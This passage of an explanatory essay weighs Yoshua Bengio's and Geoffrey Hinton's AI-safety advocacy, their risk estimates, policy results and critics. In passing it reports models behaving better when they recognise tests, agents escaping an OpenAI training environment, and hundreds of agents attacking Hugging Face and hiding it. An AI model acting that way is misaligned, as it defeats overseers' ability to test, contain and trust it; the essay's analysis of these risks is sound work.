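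Bengio's appeal to staff to quit is harder to reconcile with his plan. LawZero needs companies to adopt its safety check, and the employees most likely to argue for that are the ones he wants to leave. Their departure could embarrass a company into slowing down or move scarce talent to better projects, but less careful people might replace them without delaying the models. Bengio gave no evidence about which is more likely. LawZero hopes to hire about 60 people in a year, so many of those who quit would have to find safety work elsewhere.

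Bengio's warnings about motivated reasoning also apply to him, since he founded LawZero and has an obvious reason to think its approach is the promising one. His case best supports trying several methods, because he concedes that he cannot guarantee his own will work and nobody has shown that the companies' methods will fail. In November he still warned that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

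### Hinton and the Nobel Prize

Hinton founded no organisation but gave talks and interviews. The Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared with John Hopfield in October 2024, made people more likely to listen to him. The Nobel committee honoured him largely for the Boltzmann machine, the invention he had always preferred to backpropagation. In his speech at the Nobel banquet he warned that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. The prize is evidence of his scientific achievement, not of the accuracy of his forecasts, though newspapers have often mentioned the prize and the forecasts together.

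Until 2025, Geoffrey Hinton usually said that he had no solution to the problem of controlling AI more intelligent than people. That August, at a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that engineers build AI with something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. He argued that a mother and baby are the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

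Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with comparing people to babies, who make few decisions, and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. LeCun wrote that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own proposal to build fixed objectives and limits into machines. Hinton and LeCun nearly agreed on the goal but still disagreed about whether engineers could achieve it.

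Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026) summarises in Chinese an October 2026 interview in which Hinton suggested that companies might train models on good behaviour first and introduce the rest of human writing afterwards. He reasoned that a child who grows up among liars does not become honest just because a parent later says to be honest. He offered no experiment to support this.

Hinton wants a powerful system whose goal is people's well-being. If training got that goal slightly wrong, the system would pursue the wrong thing very effectively. Bengio's predictor would have no goal, so a mistake would only produce a bad estimate, though people might still act on it.

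### The Senate briefing and drug-style approval

On 16 September 2026, Hinton spoke at a private briefing for senators of both parties. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face hack (Stan (2026), *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act (Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he told an interviewer that the meeting had made him only slightly more hopeful, because the senators who came were the ones already worried (Huxiu).

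Hinton thought his most effective argument with the senators was a comparison with medicine. A drug company has to prove to a regulator that a new drug is safe before selling it. Hinton wants developers of advanced AI to prove to independent evaluators that a model is safe before releasing it. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

The comparison is useful because it moves the burden of proof from the public to the company, but it has two weaknesses. Bengio notes that advanced models often recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug cannot do. Approval before release would also come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company was using to train and test them. Hinton acknowledged this problem in October, when he said that a model file does nothing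 by itself and that the risk begins when a company runs the model to test it. Bengio's demand that developers show a system is safe to train would cover such accidents, but it is harder to meet because evaluators would have to judge a system that does not exist yet.

Hinton was less enthusiastic about a bill that would have let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. He told CNN that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). That week, a Republican senator tried to pass the bill by a fast procedure, but a single objection from another Republican stopped it.

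### Hinton's estimates of catastrophe

| Date | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 50%, after refusing to give a number | AI killing billions of people |
| May 2024 | 50% | People having to confront an AI that tries to take over, 5 to 20 years from then |
| June 2024 | More than 50% as his own opinion, 10–20% after allowing for other people's | Existential catastrophe |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
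| September 2026 | "Significant", with experts guessing at the odds | Loss of control |

These figures are compatible because they describe different events. If there is a 50% chance that an AI tries to take over, and a 20% to 40% chance that it succeeds if it tries, the chance of catastrophe is 10% to 20%. Hinton did not present his numbers this way.

Hinton's two figures from June 2024 differ because the lower one takes his colleagues' views into account. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Giving that estimate a weight of 78% and a personal estimate of 50% the other 22% would give about 15%. It is sensible to consider other experts' views, but averaging Hinton's public figure with the survey counts those views twice. Reporters rarely mention that his 10–20% figure already includes them.

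By September 2026 Hinton was calling the risk significant and saying that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). This is the most defensible of his statements, and he could have said it from the start. Bengio has moved the same way. Wiblin recalled that Bengio had put the risk at 20% in 2023, but in 2026 Bengio declined to give a figure because there is no scientific way to calculate it. He argues that even a 1% chance that everyone dies is unacceptable, so the exact number should not affect the decision to act. That is true for precautions that sacrifice little, but for those that sacrifice a lot, such as halting a technology that could cure diseases, it matters a great deal whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

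### What their efforts changed

The legal record is mixed:

| Measure | Their part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI bill, C-27 | Bengio urged Parliament to pass it | Stopped in January 2025 |
| California's safety bill, SB 1047 | Both endorsed it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| European code of practice for general-purpose AI | Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted its safety rules | Published in July 2025; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused |
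| Licences for advanced AI in the United States | Bengio called for strict rules in 2023 | No federal law by the time of Hinton's briefing |

The European code is Bengio's clearest success, because it describes how companies can comply with a law that already binds them. A year after the veto, California adopted a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The researchers' endorsements may have helped, but many other people's work did too. Bengio had less effect in Canada, where the AI minister said the government did not plan to revive C-27 and wanted rules that were "light, tight, [and] right" (BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*).

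On the day of Hinton's briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the US Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass anything before the November elections. That same week, President Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes", according to AFP. At the UN Security Council, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

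They have had more success getting attention and money. Governments rarely give a new nonprofit up to C$300 million, and Bengio's reputation was surely a large part of why they did so for his. He also advises a joint British-Canadian fund for research on controlling AI (Government of Canada (2025)). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke to the Security Council, and Bengio wrote that their speeches were very similar to his. On 28 September, he and Hinton published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on whether AI that automates AI research could set off an explosion of progress. They called the evidence preliminary.

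It is hard to tell how much of this the two men caused. They had given much the same warnings since 2023, but the Security Council held its meeting only after AI agents had attacked a real company. Their earlier work probably affected whom governments called after the attack.

Their effect on research is smaller. Bengio told Wiblin that his time with governments had taught him how slowly people change their minds. He said speeches and television interviews rarely persuaded people, but hours of conversation with one person often did. The companies had not taken up Scientist AI, and he said he could see them letting AI systems they did not trust design the next generation, which he called their most dangerous bet.

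### Critics who think the effort misdirected

Some critics think Bengio and Hinton are preparing for the wrong problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what systems may do. They would rather strengthen society's defences in areas such as cybersecurity and public health than restrict who can build advanced models. They warn that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and make the world more fragile.

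Bengio told Wiblin that treating future AI as a normal technology is the biggest mistake governments make. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly about speed. The agents' attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports Bengio's view, since hundreds of agents cooperated and hid what they had done. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because better security might have stopped the agents. Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power, so he wants several governments to control the most advanced AI. Critics can fairly reply that such a coalition would itself be very powerful.

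Other critics think Bengio and Hinton ask for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long written about the danger from AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can yet make a superhuman system safe, and that governments should stop everyone from building one. On that view, drug-style approval is useful only if the regulator refuses every application. Bengio and Hinton both signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. But Hinton said a year later that AI development would not simply stop.

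Many safety researchers accept the danger but still prefer to work on the companies' existing models. Wiblin put their case to Bengio with round numbers. If fixing the most reckless practices cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect method could cut it by only ten more percentage points. Bengio answered that the world can afford to do both. That is true of money, since LawZero costs very little compared with the companies' budgets. But experienced researchers are scarcer, and in his October 2026 appeal he asked them to choose between the two.
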